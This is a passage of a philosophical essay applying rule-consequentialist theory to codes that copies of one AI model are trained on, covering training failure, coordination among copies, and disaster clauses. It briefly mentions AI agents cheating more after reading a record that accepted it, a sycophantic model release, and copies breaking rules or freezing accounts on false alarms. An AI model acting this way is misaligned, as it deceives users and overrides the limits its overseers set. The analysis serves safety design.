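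Teaching formulations also suit AI because they account for the chance that teaching a difficult code will fail. According to *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, Mulgan reads Hooker as already evaluating attempts to teach a code. But Hooker values a code as if the teaching has worked, then subtracts points for the effort of teaching it but not for the chance that the teaching fails. In the example with harmless failure, suppose that training on code B takes no more effort than training on code A but succeeds only 70 percent of the time. Hooker's method would leave B's score at 108, while a teaching formulation would lower it to 84, below A's 90.

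Training differs from teaching in some respects. According to the Stanford entry, the teaching formulation is attractive partly because it is closely connected with the idea that moral rules should be public knowledge. When a society teaches a code to everyone, everyone knows what it is. But a developer can train a model on a code that it never publishes, and the people who deal with the copies may not know what to expect of them. An evaluator who wants the benefits of publicity therefore has to require publication separately.

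Another difference is how much a code may demand. Hooker and Mulgan both expect the ideal code to stay moderate because selfless rules are hard to teach. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, doubts that this argument works even for people. Novice Buddhists learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self, and societies have taught their members to accept human sacrifice and suicide attacks. Sauchelli argues that it is unclear whether such teaching took much effort beyond starting early.

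Models may resist a demanding code even less, since developers don't have to overcome a child's natural partiality to itself and its family. If the difficulty of teaching a code were the only limit on how demanding it should be, the best code for copies might be extremely demanding. The risk of failure is another limit if demanding codes are more likely to fail in training or do more harm when they fail. Developers would have to find out by experiment whether this is so.

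Sauchelli's *Acceptance Based or Teaching Based Rule Consequentialism* (2024) concludes that teaching formulations are no better than acceptance-based ones, given certain requirements that rule consequentialism should ideally meet. The choice between them matters less for copies of one model than for people. The expected value of training on a code is the sum of each possible result's value times its probability, minus the cost of training. If the only possible results are full acceptance and total failure, this is Tobia's weighted score with costs included. Training a model on a code is close to literally teaching it the code, but the evaluator still has to do the same calculation.

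### When every copy may fail

The weighted score treats a 10 percent chance of disaster for everyone the same as a certain disaster for a tenth of the population, if the total harm is the same. Some evaluators will want to be more cautious. The most cautious option is maximin, which scores each code by its lowest value and selects code 4 in Tobia's table. Tobia lists maximin as a possible approach that nobody had defended in this debate, although Yeo had suggested it as a fallback for human rejecters.

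Maximin correctly selects code A in the harmful case above, because −50 is better than −1,000. But it ignores probabilities and benefits. Suppose code C, which forbids copies from doing almost anything, is worth 5 if training succeeds and −49 if it fails. Maximin ranks C above A, which gives up 95 units in the likely case to save one in the unlikely case. If not running the model at all is worth 0, maximin ranks that above any code that could do harm if training fails.

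Limiting how bad the worst case can be avoids most of these problems. Tobia sketches an approach, Anomaly Avoidance, that first excludes codes that might lead to unusually bad results and then picks the remaining code with the highest weighted score. This could exclude every code if taken literally, since almost any training might go terribly wrong. A workable version would exclude a code only if the probability of a sufficiently bad result exceeded a threshold, such as one in a thousand.

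Tobia also mentions the opposite approach, Plausible Expectation, which ignores improbable acceptance levels. This would be dangerous for copies. Suppose testing has reduced the probability of failure to 2.4 percent, as in the earlier calculation about hidden failures, and an evaluator ignores anything below 5 percent. Code B then scores 120 and Code A scores 100. If the evaluator includes the possibility of failure, A scores higher, with 96.4 to B's 93.1.

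A limit changes the choice between A and B only when failure is quite improbable, because A already has the higher weighted score if the probability of failure is above about 2.1 percent. At 1 percent, B has the higher weighted score, by 108.8 to 98.5, but a limit of one in a thousand on the probability of results as bad as −1,000 would still exclude it. An evaluator who applies that limit gives up 10.3 units of expected value and needs a reason to do so.

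The figure of −1,000 is already supposed to include all the harm from a shared failure, so the fact that all the copies fail together is not a sufficient reason to give that outcome extra weight. This is true even though good and bad luck cannot even out over a single training run. If the figure leaves out some of the harm, the evaluator should correct it.

A better reason is that nobody knows the figure very well. Under code A, the people who approve decisions limit what failed copies can do. Under code B, there may be no such limit, and −1,000 could be far too optimistic. If the true value were −10,000, code B would be worth only 18.8 even with a 1 percent chance of failure. The probability is uncertain too, particularly for failures that tests are bad at detecting. Excluding codes like B protects against mistakes in both estimates without requiring the evaluator to give up nearly everything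 for a slightly better worst case, as maximin can.

The exact limit of one in a thousand is somewhat arbitrary, and critics could object that it is as arbitrary as Hooker's 90 percent. But there is a principled way to decide which results it should cover. It should apply to failures after which people could no longer retrain the copies, switch them off or repair most of the damage. When people can correct a failure, as OpenAI did by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o within days of releasing the sycophantic one, the weighted score is probably enough, since the main loss is the harm done before the correction.

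## Writing rules that depend on whether others comply

Many rules in human moral codes are conditional, meaning that what they require depends on what other agents do. Hooker assumed less than full acceptance largely to allow for such rules. Whether a code for copies of an AI model needs conditional rules depends on what those rules achieve among people, and on whether the agents who break the code are other copies or outsiders.

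### What conditional rules do for people

One purpose of such rules is to excuse people from sacrifices that would achieve nothing. If nearly all the factories on a river discharge their waste into it, an owner who pays to burn waste instead doesn't make the river any cleaner. Hooker writes, in a passage Smith quotes, that the theory must not require sacrifices "for others who are able to follow the same rule but won't". Smith suggests that Hooker's code should therefore include a rule against making a costly contribution to a public good when too few others are contributing for it to help.

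A similar rule could excuse people when enough others are already contributing. Brandt rejected such a rule because most people would too easily believe that their own contribution was unnecessary, and Hooker agreed. Smith replies that it is sometimes perfectly clear that a contribution is unnecessary, and that a genuine consequentialist would then tell people not to make it.

Other rules require people to do more when others do less. Hooker and Fletcher explain that Hooker's rule about helping others does not cap what a person must give at the amount they would have to give if everyone gave. A person must still help when others who could help refuse, up to a limit on total self-sacrifice. This is compatible with excusing the factory owner, because extra help reaches people in need, while burning one factory's waste benefits nobody.

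A third group of rules covers punishment and self-defense, which matter only if someone does wrong. Many prohibitions need no condition. Hooker and Fletcher's example is the rule against killing innocent people, which one should follow however bad other people's moral views are.

Conditions written for people also have to be simple. Hooker and Fletcher imagine a code with one list of duties for 100 percent acceptance, another for 99 percent, and so on. Ridge, who favors conditional rules, admits that broad categories such as "most people accept the rules" might be better because they are easier to learn. A model could probably learn the detailed code, but a copy that sees only one customer's files cannot tell 98 percent acceptance from 97.

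### Smith's three factories

Smith argues that conditional rules can leave a code without any definite value. In Smith's example, three factories stand on a river. The river stays healthy if at most one of them discharges its waste and becomes severely polluted if two or three do. A factory that doesn't discharge its waste burns it, which costs more but does no other damage. The owners cannot make an agreement, and their code, code C, has three rules:

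- If both other factories are discharging, discharge.
- If one other factory is discharging and one is burning, burn.
- If neither of the other factories is discharging, discharge.

Each rule gives the best response to what the other two factories do, but there are two ways for everyone to obey the code. If all three discharge, each obeys the first rule, and the river is polluted. If one discharges and two burn, the one that discharges obeys the third rule, the two that burn obey the second, and the river is healthy. If all three burn, each breaks the third rule, and if exactly two discharge, all three break a rule.

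Universal acceptance of code C therefore has no single outcome, and Smith concludes that nobody can rank the code above or below its rivals. A lower acceptance rate doesn't help. With 100 such rivers and 90 percent acceptance, all three owners on some rivers would accept the code, and each of those groups could still obey it in either way. Replacing the three rules with "do whatever maximizes the good in your circumstances" doesn't help either, since three owners who all discharge also obey that rule.

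Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) describes the same problem with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The result is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Each agent does best by pushing if and only if the other pushes, but both can follow that rule by not pushing, and the result is then worth 4 units less than if both had pushed.

An evaluator could handle this uncertainty the way Yeo handles uncertainty about rejecters, by estimating how likely each pattern is. Suppose a healthy river is worth 30 units and each factory that burns loses 6. Code C is then worth 0 if all three discharge and 30 − 12 = 18 if only one does. If the owners have a probability g of settling into the better pattern, the code's expected value is 18g. An unconditional rule to burn is worth 30 − 18 = 12, so code C is better if g is above two-thirds. Real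 owners could often reach that level by watching one another or following precedent. So for people, the objection shows that acceptance alone doesn't determine a code's value, but it doesn't show that the value can't be estimated.

### When copies run the factories

No published work seems to apply Smith's example to copies of a model, so the following is derived from the example. Suppose a copy of the same model runs each of the three factories, all three copies have identical information, and the model always makes the same choice when given the same input. Then either all three discharge or all three burn. If all three burn, they break the third rule, so the copies can obey code C only if all three discharge, which is worth 0.

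The copies would all discharge, whatever they expected of one another. A copy that expected the others to discharge would discharge under the first rule, and one that expected them to burn would discharge under the third. Copying thus removes Smith's indeterminacy, but the river ends up polluted.

Brandt's worry about excusing people too easily suggests changing the third rule to "if neither of the other factories is discharging, burn". The copies can now obey the code by all burning, which is worth 12 units, but they can still obey it by all discharging. Which they do depends on what they expect each other to do, and a false report that the other factories were discharging could mislead all three at once. An unconditional rule to burn is also worth 12 units and doesn't have this weakness.

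The copies could do slightly better by choosing at random. Let each discharge with probability d, independently of the others. The river stays healthy if none or exactly one discharges, which has the probability

(1 − d)³ + 3d(1 − d)² = 1 − 3d² + 2d³

The expected cost of burning is 3 × 6 × (1 − d), so the expected value is

V(d) = 30(1 − 3d² + 2d³) − 18(1 − d) = 12 + 18d − 90d² + 60d³

The slope of this curve, 18 − 180d + 180d², is zero when d² − d + 0.1 = 0. The smaller solution, d = (1 − √0.6)/2 ≈ 0.113, gives the highest value, about 13.

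| Rule that all three copies follow | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Code C | All discharge | 0 |
| Always burn | All burn | 12 |
| Discharge with probability 0.113 | River healthy 96.5 percent of the time | About 13 |
| Factory 1 discharges, factories 2 and 3 burn | One discharges | 18 |

Choosing at random gains only one unit over always burning and carries a 3.5 percent chance of pollution. The gain also depends on the copies choosing independently. If all three acted on the same random draw, they would all discharge 11.3 percent of the time and all burn otherwise, for an expected value of only 0.887 × 12 = 10.6. If they share a draw some of the time and choose independently otherwise, the random rule is worse than always burning once the correlation between copies exceeds about 0.42. In the participation experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, the correlation was about twice that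 when calls to a model shared an identifier.

Assigning roles is much better. It requires only one code for all the copies, as long as each copy can tell from its input which factory it runs.

Shared dispositions can also be an advantage. In Whiff and Poof, two copies that always choose alike never get 0. In another of Regan's examples, two agents choose among three options without communicating. They get 2 units if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. Regan advises people to settle for the first option, because trying for 3 units without any cue has only a 50 percent chance of success, which gives an expected value of 1.5. Two copies with the same firm preference for the second option would get 3. Copying helps when the best plan is for everyone to do the same thing, and causes trouble when the plan needs agents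 to act differently.

### Getting copies to act differently

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) considers interchangeable agents that share a goal and all use the same strategy. It proves that if no small change to the strategy's probabilities would improve the group's result, then no single agent could improve it by acting differently from the rest. This is because if one agent could improve the result by choosing some action more often, the result would also improve if every agent in the same position chose that action slightly more often, which is a small change to the shared strategy.

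The random rule for the factories is an example. A copy that burns saves the river only if exactly one of the other two discharges. When d is 0.113, the probability of this is 2d(1 − d) = 0.2, so burning has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 30 = 6, equal to its cost, and no single copy can improve the result by switching to always burning or always discharging.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result, since the case where every copy discharges also meets its conditions. One copy that burned while the others discharged would waste 6 units. If all three copies burned 5 percent of the time, the expected value would fall from 0 to about −0.7, and the group would do better than 0 only if they burned more than 24 percent of the time. Training that improves a model in small steps could therefore get stuck with every copy discharging and the river polluted. Developers can reduce this danger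 by starting training from several different strategies or by assigning roles to the copies.

People often avoid the problem by using cues. Regan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that two people who must both write "heads" or both write "tails" will usually succeed by writing "heads", which stands out. When people need to act differently from each other, precedent can help. If two people happen to take different roles once, each can keep the same role next time. Copies need a written record to do this, because separate sessions normally have no shared memory.

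Regan's example of a public lawn suggests a method for larger groups. Walkers have 1,000 opportunities a year to take a shortcut across the grass, and the best total is 100 crossings. At each opportunity, the walker could cross with a probability of one in ten. If 100 people have ten opportunities each, everyone can instead cross exactly once, which produces 100 crossings without randomness.

Copies that don't remember earlier sessions cannot count their own crossings, but they could decide whether to cross using a number in their input. If session numbers are evenly distributed, a rule to cross only when the last digit is 7 would produce about 100 crossings. The first digit would be a bad choice if numbers created at the same moment started with the same digits, as in the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues.

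### Harsanyi and the ethical voter

Several theories avoid conditional rules among cooperators by choosing one plan for all of them and taking only outsiders' behavior as given. Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, used models from economics to compare rule utilitarianism with act utilitarianism. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's strategy as given, while a rule utilitarian looks for the best strategy on the assumption that all rule utilitarians will use it. Harsanyi argued that rules, such as the practice of keeping promises, also affect people's expectations and incentives, but that the two theories give different advice even without these effects.

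The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* discusses a later example of Harsanyi's, in which a measure that all 1,000 voters favor will pass only if every one of them votes. Rule utilitarians would all vote. Harsanyi thought that act utilitarians would each vote only if reasonably sure that the other 999 would, so the measure would probably fail. The post assumes that the measure is worth 2,000 units and that each vote has a disutility of 1. Voting is then worthwhile if the chance that everyone else votes is at least 1 in 2,000, so "reasonably sure" is far too strong a condition.

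This corrects Harsanyi's arithmetic but doesn't ensure a good outcome. A reader commenting on the post points out that act utilitarians could settle into voting with a fixed probability. With the post's figures, each would vote 99.2 percent of the time. About 992 people would go to the trouble of voting in each election, but the measure would pass only about once in 2,000 elections.

Harsanyi's assumption that everyone uses the same strategy is literally true of copies of one model. If their strategy is to vote, all 1,000 vote and the result is worth 1,000 units. But according to the post, everyone should stay home if the chance that somebody fails to turn up is above one half. With 1,000 copies, that happens if each copy independently fails just 0.07 percent of the time. An unconditional rule to do one's part therefore works badly when success depends on every copy.

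Feddersen and Sandroni (2006) extend the approach to large elections in which voting is burdensome and no single vote decides the result. Their ethical voters vote when they conclude that people of their type ought to, and this duty depends on how others behave. *A Theory of Participation in Elections* (2002), an earlier version, calls the outcome consistent when people's behavior matches the duties that follow from that behavior. In this kind of model, each group's best rule is for members to vote if their personal burden is below a cut-off. The model predicts high turnout.

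A cut-off is useful for copies because it lets a single rule produce different actions. Suppose the cost of burning at each factory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 units, and each copy knows only its own factory's cost. The average is still 6, so always burning is still worth 12. If each copy discharges when its cost is among the highest share d of possible costs, the expected value is

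30(1 − 3d² + 2d³) − 18(1 − d)²

This is highest when d = 0.2, which means burning whenever the cost is below 9.6. The rule is worth 15.4 units, more than always burning or choosing at random, and it needs no communication. A manager who knew all three costs could average 21 units by letting the factory with the highest cost discharge.

In *Ethical Voting in Heterogenous Groups*, Grillo (2020) objects that in models like Feddersen and Sandroni's, the strength of people's preferences doesn't affect whether they vote, contrary to the evidence. This counts against the models as descriptions of human voters, but it matters less for a code, because the people writing it can make the cut-off depend on what is at stake as well as on the cost.

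### Regan's co-operative utilitarianism

It is a mistake to assume that everyone uses the same strategy if some do not. *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?* (Alger, Dierks and Laslier, 2025) studies voters who ask what would happen if others behaved as they do. It distinguishes voters who ask this about everyone from those who ask it only about supporters of their own side. A copy would similarly have to choose whether to ask about copies of its own model or about all agents in its position.

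Regan's answer is that agents should find out who is actually cooperating. Under co-operative utilitarianism, an agent takes five steps:

1. Be willing to join others in producing the best results.
2. Identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving or is disposed to behave.
4. Work out the best plan for the cooperators, given what the others do.
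5. Do one's own part in that plan.

Suppose the lawn has 500 selfish users who will cross no matter what anyone else does, and 500 crossings do all the damage possible. Regan concludes that the 500 unselfish people should cross too, because staying off would not prevent any damage. Under a rule to do what would be best if everyone in the same position did it, they would stay off the grass for no benefit. If there are no other cooperators, an agent who follows Regan's theory does the most good they can alone.

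Smith allows that Regan's theory may escape the objection about indeterminate value. It can do so because the cooperators respond to outsiders but plan their own actions together. The factory code can have the same structure. If people run some of the factories and copies run the others, the copies' code could say:

- If no person's factory discharges, the lowest-numbered factory run by a copy discharges and any other copies burn.
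- If one person's factory discharges, all the copies burn.
- If two people's factories discharge, the remaining copy discharges.

The result is worth 18 units in the first two cases and 0 in the third, where burning would have made it −6. These are the best possible results given what the people do, and there is only one way for the copies to obey the code. But this holds only if the people don't base their choices on what the copies do.

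The indeterminacy could return if the outsider were another company's model with a conditional rule of its own. If Whiff and Poof were two such models, each with a rule to push only if the other does, they could again both obey by not pushing. The companies could prevent this by agreeing on a joint plan, or by publishing their codes so that one model's plan could be designed around the other's. Regan's second step would then be the difficult one in practice, because a copy would need a reliable way to tell whether another agent was following the agreed plan. (Whether a copy should also treat its own choice as settling what other copies do is a separate question.)

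### Noncompliance by copies and by outsiders

When people or other AI systems break the rules, copies still need all the kinds of conditional rule that people do. For example, it would be wasteful for a copy to pay to burn waste to protect a river that outsiders have already ruined. Copies may also have to help when others refuse. Hooker limits this duty by how much the helper sacrifices, but when a copy helps, the money or time usually comes from the company or customer paying for it. A code for copies would need to specify how much of that money or time they may spend.

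When the rule-breakers are copies in the same situation, however, there may be no complying copies left to make up for them. Copies in other situations might still comply, and they could help by refusing to join in, discarding faulty work and telling people what they have found. Punishment is less useful. It deters people partly because they remember it and expect it to happen again, but a copy whose session has ended cannot learn from a penalty. Retraining can change the model's disposition, but that is a decision for the developer.

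A rule that excuses copies from complying when other copies don't comply is particularly risky. In the cheating experiments described earlier, agents cheated much more often after reading a sentence in the record accepting it. If the agents' rule had required honesty only when others were honest, any report of cheating, even a forged one, would have permitted every agent that read it to cheat. A safer rule is for copies to keep complying unless doing so clearly achieves nothing, and to have a human confirm this before they stop.

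An evaluator also has to examine the code's instructions for situations that never arise if everyone complies. Podgorski retells a more extreme version of Parfit's pacifism example, in which the rule is to kill as many others as possible if someone else is violent first. Like Parfit's version, it does as well as plain pacifism if everyone obeys it. A similarly terrible instruction about how to treat copies that break the rules would do no harm as long as every copy complied. Developers can find such problems by testing how a model responds to staged misconduct.

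### Experiments with models that play against each other

Experiments on repeated games give some idea of how models respond to noncompliance. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) had language models play the game repeatedly against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and forgive. They adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. This is encouraging evidence about how they deal with outsiders, but the opponents were not copies of the models.

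Retaliation between copies can go wrong in the way Smith described. Two copies that play tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, can cooperate forever or defect forever, depending on their opening moves. The 13 fixed strategies for cooperation games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) include ordinary tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating, and "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting. Two copies that both followed the suspicious version would never cooperate.

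Even copies that open by cooperating are vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident occurs. The study also includes a generous version that forgives 10 percent of defections. If both players used it, one accident would lead to nine further defections on average. Copies that deal with each other repeatedly therefore need a rule more forgiving than this one, or a way to report and correct mistakes.

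According to the study's title, models from different companies and generations differ in how cooperative they are. Developers should therefore repeat such tests for each new version and not assume that another company's model will behave like their own.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) seems to be the only published experiment in which models were told that they were playing against themselves. It uses a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common fund that then grows and is shared equally. If there are four players and the fund grows by 60 percent, a player who is the only one to pay in 1 unit gets back 0.4, but if all four pay in 1 unit, each gets back 1.6.

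The best plan in this game is for everyone to contribute, so a model that cooperated perfectly with its copies here might still fail in the three-factory example, where the copies have to take different roles. The experiments by Ezaki and colleagues are closer to that example, because the best result required some calls to participate and others not to. Calls with separate identifiers roughly matched independent random choice, which in the factory example yields 13 of a possible 18 units. To find out whether copies can get the other 5 units, developers would have to assign them roles and test whether they keep to those roles, including when another factory breaks the plan.

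## Deciding whether to keep a rule for preventing disasters

Hooker's ideal code includes a disaster clause, which requires an agent to break any other rule when necessary to prevent disaster. The agent has to judge for itself when that is necessary. When a person misjudges an emergency, the result is usually one wrongful act. If copies of an AI model had the clause, a single misjudgment could lead thousands of them to break the same rule at the same time.

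### Rule worship and other people's failures

Critics used to accuse rule consequentialists of rule worship, or sticking to the rules even when the result would obviously be disastrous. Driver (2002), reviewing *Ideal Code, Real World*, mentions the standard example of a murderer who asks where the intended victim is. Under Hooker's rule for preventing disasters, nobody has to reveal the hiding place just to avoid lying. Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same answer to the charge and cites Brandt in support.

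Hooker argues that the clause does not turn the theory into act consequentialism. Act consequentialism permits a lie whenever lying would do slightly more good, but the clause applies only when the difference in expected value is far larger. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, adds that the clause is not ad hoc. Hooker includes it for the same reason he includes any rule, which is that a code with it would have better consequences than a code without it.

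The clause also covers harm that remains because other people do not do their part. As Sauchelli explains, Hooker's code may require people to spend a certain amount of time helping others. If more than 10 percent of people fail to comply, the rest may have to do more than the rules normally ask, provided the extra sacrifice would do a great deal of good. Hooker and Fletcher say that when every option is disastrous, the agent must prevent the bigger disaster.

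How bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster depends on which rule the agent would have to break to prevent it. Hooker, whom Woodard quotes, thinks that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but only a much larger one can justify seriously injuring an innocent person. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, shows that a single standard would fail, because it would be permissible to cut off one person's legs to save another's life if one death always counted as a disaster, and wrong to break a promise to save a life if one death never did.

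### Whether "disaster" needs a sharp boundary

In *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, Kahn (2013) considers the objection that rule consequentialists have no principled way to tell disasters from lesser harms. In Kahn's thought experiment, as Woollard retells it, a demon will torture 8 million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should clearly lie. Kahn then reduces the number of victims one at a time. At some point, Kahn supposes, the harm will be too small to count as a disaster, and John will have to tell the truth. Arneson had already asked in 2005 why it should be right to follow the rules when they lead to a near disaster if it is wrong to follow them when they lead to a disaster.

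Kahn answers that "disaster" has a precise meaning here. A situation is a disaster if letting everyone break a rule to prevent it, when there is no other way, would have greater net value than not letting them. This definition compares two quantities, so it should give a definite answer for every number of Londoners. Kahn also argues that every plausible moral theory needs something like a disaster clause, so even if the idea is vague, that is no reason to prefer a rival theory.

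Woollard agrees that the code itself determines what counts as a disaster but denies that the boundary is sharp. Kahn's definition leaves out the burden of teaching the code, and an exact boundary for every rule and situation would be very hard to learn. People would also have to see a huge moral difference between torturing n victims and torturing n − 1, although the two cases are almost identical. Woollard compares this with a code that treated pain on Tuesdays as less important than pain on other days, which learners would want explained. The ideal code will therefore leave some cases undecided, and an agent who breaks the rule in such a case may deserve no blame but ought to feel regret.

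Woodard approaches the boundary differently. Suppose you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday and can prevent some harm only by breaking the promise. Woodard imagines a series of such cases in which the harm grows from trivial to disastrous. In every case, you have a reason to prevent the harm and a reason to keep the promise. It would be strange if one kind of reason replaced another just as the right answer changed. On Woodard's account, the disaster clause marks the cases in which the ordinary reason to prevent harm outweighs the others. This makes Arneson's question somewhat less forceful, because no new kind of reason has to appear at the boundary.

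No published work seems to apply this debate to copies of a model, but Woollard's argument suggests that a sharp boundary is easier to defend for them. A model can learn long lists of exact thresholds, and every copy gets them from the same training run. Woollard accepts that exact limits are sometimes worth having, as with a 70 mph speed limit, because they make it easier to drive safely and fairer to punish those who don't. The torture case is different because hardly anyone faces such choices. But copies that make a billion decisions will face many borderline cases, and their developer has good reason to want them all to respond the same way.

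An exact boundary helps mainly where a copy can measure the relevant quantity, such as the water level behind a dam. No instrument measures how bad a threatened disaster is. If a company published a rule that copies of its model may break confidentiality to save 100 or more lives, people who wanted confidential information would claim that at least that many lives were in danger.

### How much a copy must give up

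A disaster clause without limits would be extremely demanding. Starvation is a disaster, and a donation to a good charity can prevent some of it, so people would have to keep giving until they were poor themselves. Hooker therefore allows people to stop once their total sacrifice over a lifetime is significant, except in extreme cases, such as when they could save a significant proportion of humanity.

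Driver doubts that this limit fits well with the clause. If Molly could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving away her entire fortune, Hooker's limit seems to let her keep it, although many people think we must sometimes sacrifice personal projects for the greater good. Woollard raises Robert Noggle's objection, in which Alice has already given as much as morality requires and then sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. If only the total she has given matters, she is permitted to walk past.

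Woollard's solution is to separate a duty to contribute regularly to people in need from a duty to make substantial sacrifices when one is personally involved in a crisis. Being close by, having met the victim and being the only possible rescuer all help to make someone personally involved. Most people are rarely involved in this way, so the second duty is not too demanding, and a person who faced one crisis after another could eventually claim to have done enough.

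Neither approach is easy to apply to copies. A lifetime total means little for a session that lasts ten minutes. If the company counts each session separately, a million copies that each give away $20 of a customer's money will give away $20 million without any copy reaching its limit. If the company adds all the sessions together, the copies will soon reach any limit suitable for one person, and after that every copy could treat people in danger as Alice may treat the child.

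Copies taken together also face crises often. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is with someone in serious danger. A person who has ten conversations a day will meet such a case about once every three years, while copies that hold 100 million conversations a day will meet 10,000 of them daily. The copy in each case will often be personally involved in Woollard's sense, since it is talking to the victim. A code for copies could require, without limit, help that takes almost nothing, such as urging someone to call an ambulance. For anything that uses other people's money, the company or customer would have to set a budget in advance.

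### What remains when every copy complies

Hooker assumes less than full acceptance partly so that the code will contain rules about other people's failures, but a disaster clause would improve the code's consequences even at 100 percent acceptance. If everyone accepted the code and always obeyed it, nobody would need the clause to lie to a murderer or to make up for people who refuse to help. Rivers would still flood, though, and someone might have to break into a locked boathouse and take a boat to rescue a family. Forbidding that would still be rule worship.

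However, assuming full compliance does not ensure that the clause covers the right disasters. Podgorski imagines a world in which something wonderful happens if everyone does a jumping jack at noon, but the universe is destroyed if only some people do. A code could require jumping jacks even when they lead to disaster, and require people to prevent disaster in all other cases. If everyone complies, this terrible code does as well as one whose disaster clause has no exception, and it does worse only when someone fails to comply. By contrast, an exception for floods would be a mistake at any level of compliance, because floods happen whether or not people comply.

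When the agents are copies of one model, the evaluator has to ask who is failing to comply. Even if every copy obeys its code perfectly, people will still neglect safety checks and attack one another, and other companies' models will still make mistakes. The copies will therefore meet disasters of both kinds. To justify considering the clause, an evaluator needs only a realistic assumption about the people and machines around the copies, and doesn't have to suppose that 10 percent of the copies reject the code.

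The disaster-prevention clause can do little about copies that reject the code, because if training fails, no copy can be relied on to use the clause properly. If training succeeds, some copies may still break the code by chance or because of an unusual input, and others could then prevent the harm. Whether to keep the clause therefore depends mainly on how well the copies would recognize disasters.

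### What false alarms cost

Suppose copies of a model make a billion decisions, of which ten involve a real disaster that a copy could prevent by breaking a rule. The copies recognize 90 percent of these disasters. They also mistake one in every 100,000 ordinary cases for a disaster. These numbers are invented, but an error rate that low would be impressive.

The copies will prevent nine disasters and break a rule needlessly about 10,000 times, or about 1,111 times for every disaster prevented. When a copy believes it has to break a rule to prevent a disaster, the chance that it is right is 9 in 10,009, which is less than a tenth of one percent.

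In general, let b be the share of decisions that involve a real disaster, s the share of those disasters that the copies recognize and f the rate of false alarms in other cases. Then

Needless breaches per disaster averted = f(1 − b) / (s × b)

The number of copies does not appear in this formula. A thousand copies making a million decisions each would produce the same result as a million copies making a thousand each. Doubling the number of decisions would double both the needless breaches and the disasters averted. A human workforce with the same error rates would do no better, so the number of copies is not a good objection to the clause.

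The rarity of disasters matters far more. If one decision in a million involved a real disaster instead of one in 100 million, there would be about 11 needless breaches for each disaster averted. At one in 10,000 there would be about one for every nine disasters averted. Copies that handle emergency calls might thus need a disaster clause even if copies that help with homework should not have one. (Emergency work probably also produces more false alarms, since more of what the copies read is alarming.)

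Whether 1,111 needless breaches per disaster averted are too many depends on how much harm breaking the rule does. Suppose averting a disaster is worth 5,000 units, so averting nine is worth 45,000. If each needless breach does 1 unit of harm, as a small lie might, the 10,000 false alarms do 10,000 units of harm, and the clause does more good than harm. If each does 100 units of harm, because the copies shut down machinery or disclose medical records, the false alarms do a million units of harm, far more than the clause prevents.

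This gives Hooker's sliding scale a numerical basis. With these error rates, a copy should break a rule only if the disaster it believes it is preventing would be more than about 1,100 times as bad as a needless breach. An agent with better judgment would need a lower multiple. What counts as a "disaster" can therefore differ between a model and a person, or between two versions of the same model, even under the same rule.

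### When copies break a rule together

The calculation so far assumes that 10,000 needless breaches do 10,000 times as much harm as one. That may be true if the breaches are scattered over a year. But suppose a bank uses copies to watch for fraud, and they wrongly freeze 10,000 accounts within an hour. Besides inconveniencing the account holders, this could frighten other customers into withdrawing their money.

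Suppose that k simultaneous breaches do k + k²/1,000 units of harm. A single breach then does 1.001 units, and 10,000 breaches at separate times do 10,010. If all 10,000 happen at once, they do 10,000 + 100,000 = 110,000 units, more than twice the 45,000 units that the copies gain by preventing nine disasters. The clause is therefore beneficial if the breaches are spread out but harmful if they coincide, even though the ratio of needless breaches to disasters averted is the same.

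Deliberate deception makes simultaneous breaches more likely. A con artist who fools one bank clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, but someone who finds a false emergency that convinces one copy can send it to all the others, which will probably believe it too. The rate of one false alarm in 100,000 covers ordinary work, not messages designed to cause false alarms. If one such message misled 50,000 copies, the total would rise to 60,000 needless breaches, or 6,667 for each disaster averted.

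Copies can also do unnecessary harm when the disaster is real. Suppose 50 copies manage fuel deliveries for different customers, and all learn that a hospital's generator is about to run out. If each diverts a delivery, the hospital gets 50 deliveries when it needs only one, and 49 customers lose their fuel unnecessarily. Kahn's definition justifies a breach only when there is no other way to prevent the disaster, which would rule out the extra 49. But a copy that sees only its own customer's files cannot tell whether another copy has already acted. Leaving the problem to the others would be worse, since all 50 might do the same. As with the factories on the river, the company has to assign the task to one copy or give the copies a shared record where the first to act can report it.

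### The unilateralist's curse

A well-known argument about independent agents favors copies. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that would greatly affect the others. If each acts on personal judgment, the group will take the step more often than it should, because only one member has to badly underestimate the harm.

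Suppose 100 people, acting independently, each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that an emergency justifies publishing a dangerous secret. The chance that at least one will publish it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If 100 copies of a model see the same evidence and always reach the same conclusion, the chance is 1 percent. All 100 copies would then publish the secret, but this is little worse than one copy publishing it, because the damage is done once the secret is out.

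Whether copying helps therefore depends on how the harm grows with the number of agents that act. The table gives the expected harm in three cases, again with a 1 percent error rate:

| How much harm the group does | 100 independent people | 100 copies with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units if anyone acts | 63 | 1 |
| 1 unit for each agent that acts | 1 | 1 |
| The square of the number that act | 2 | 100 |

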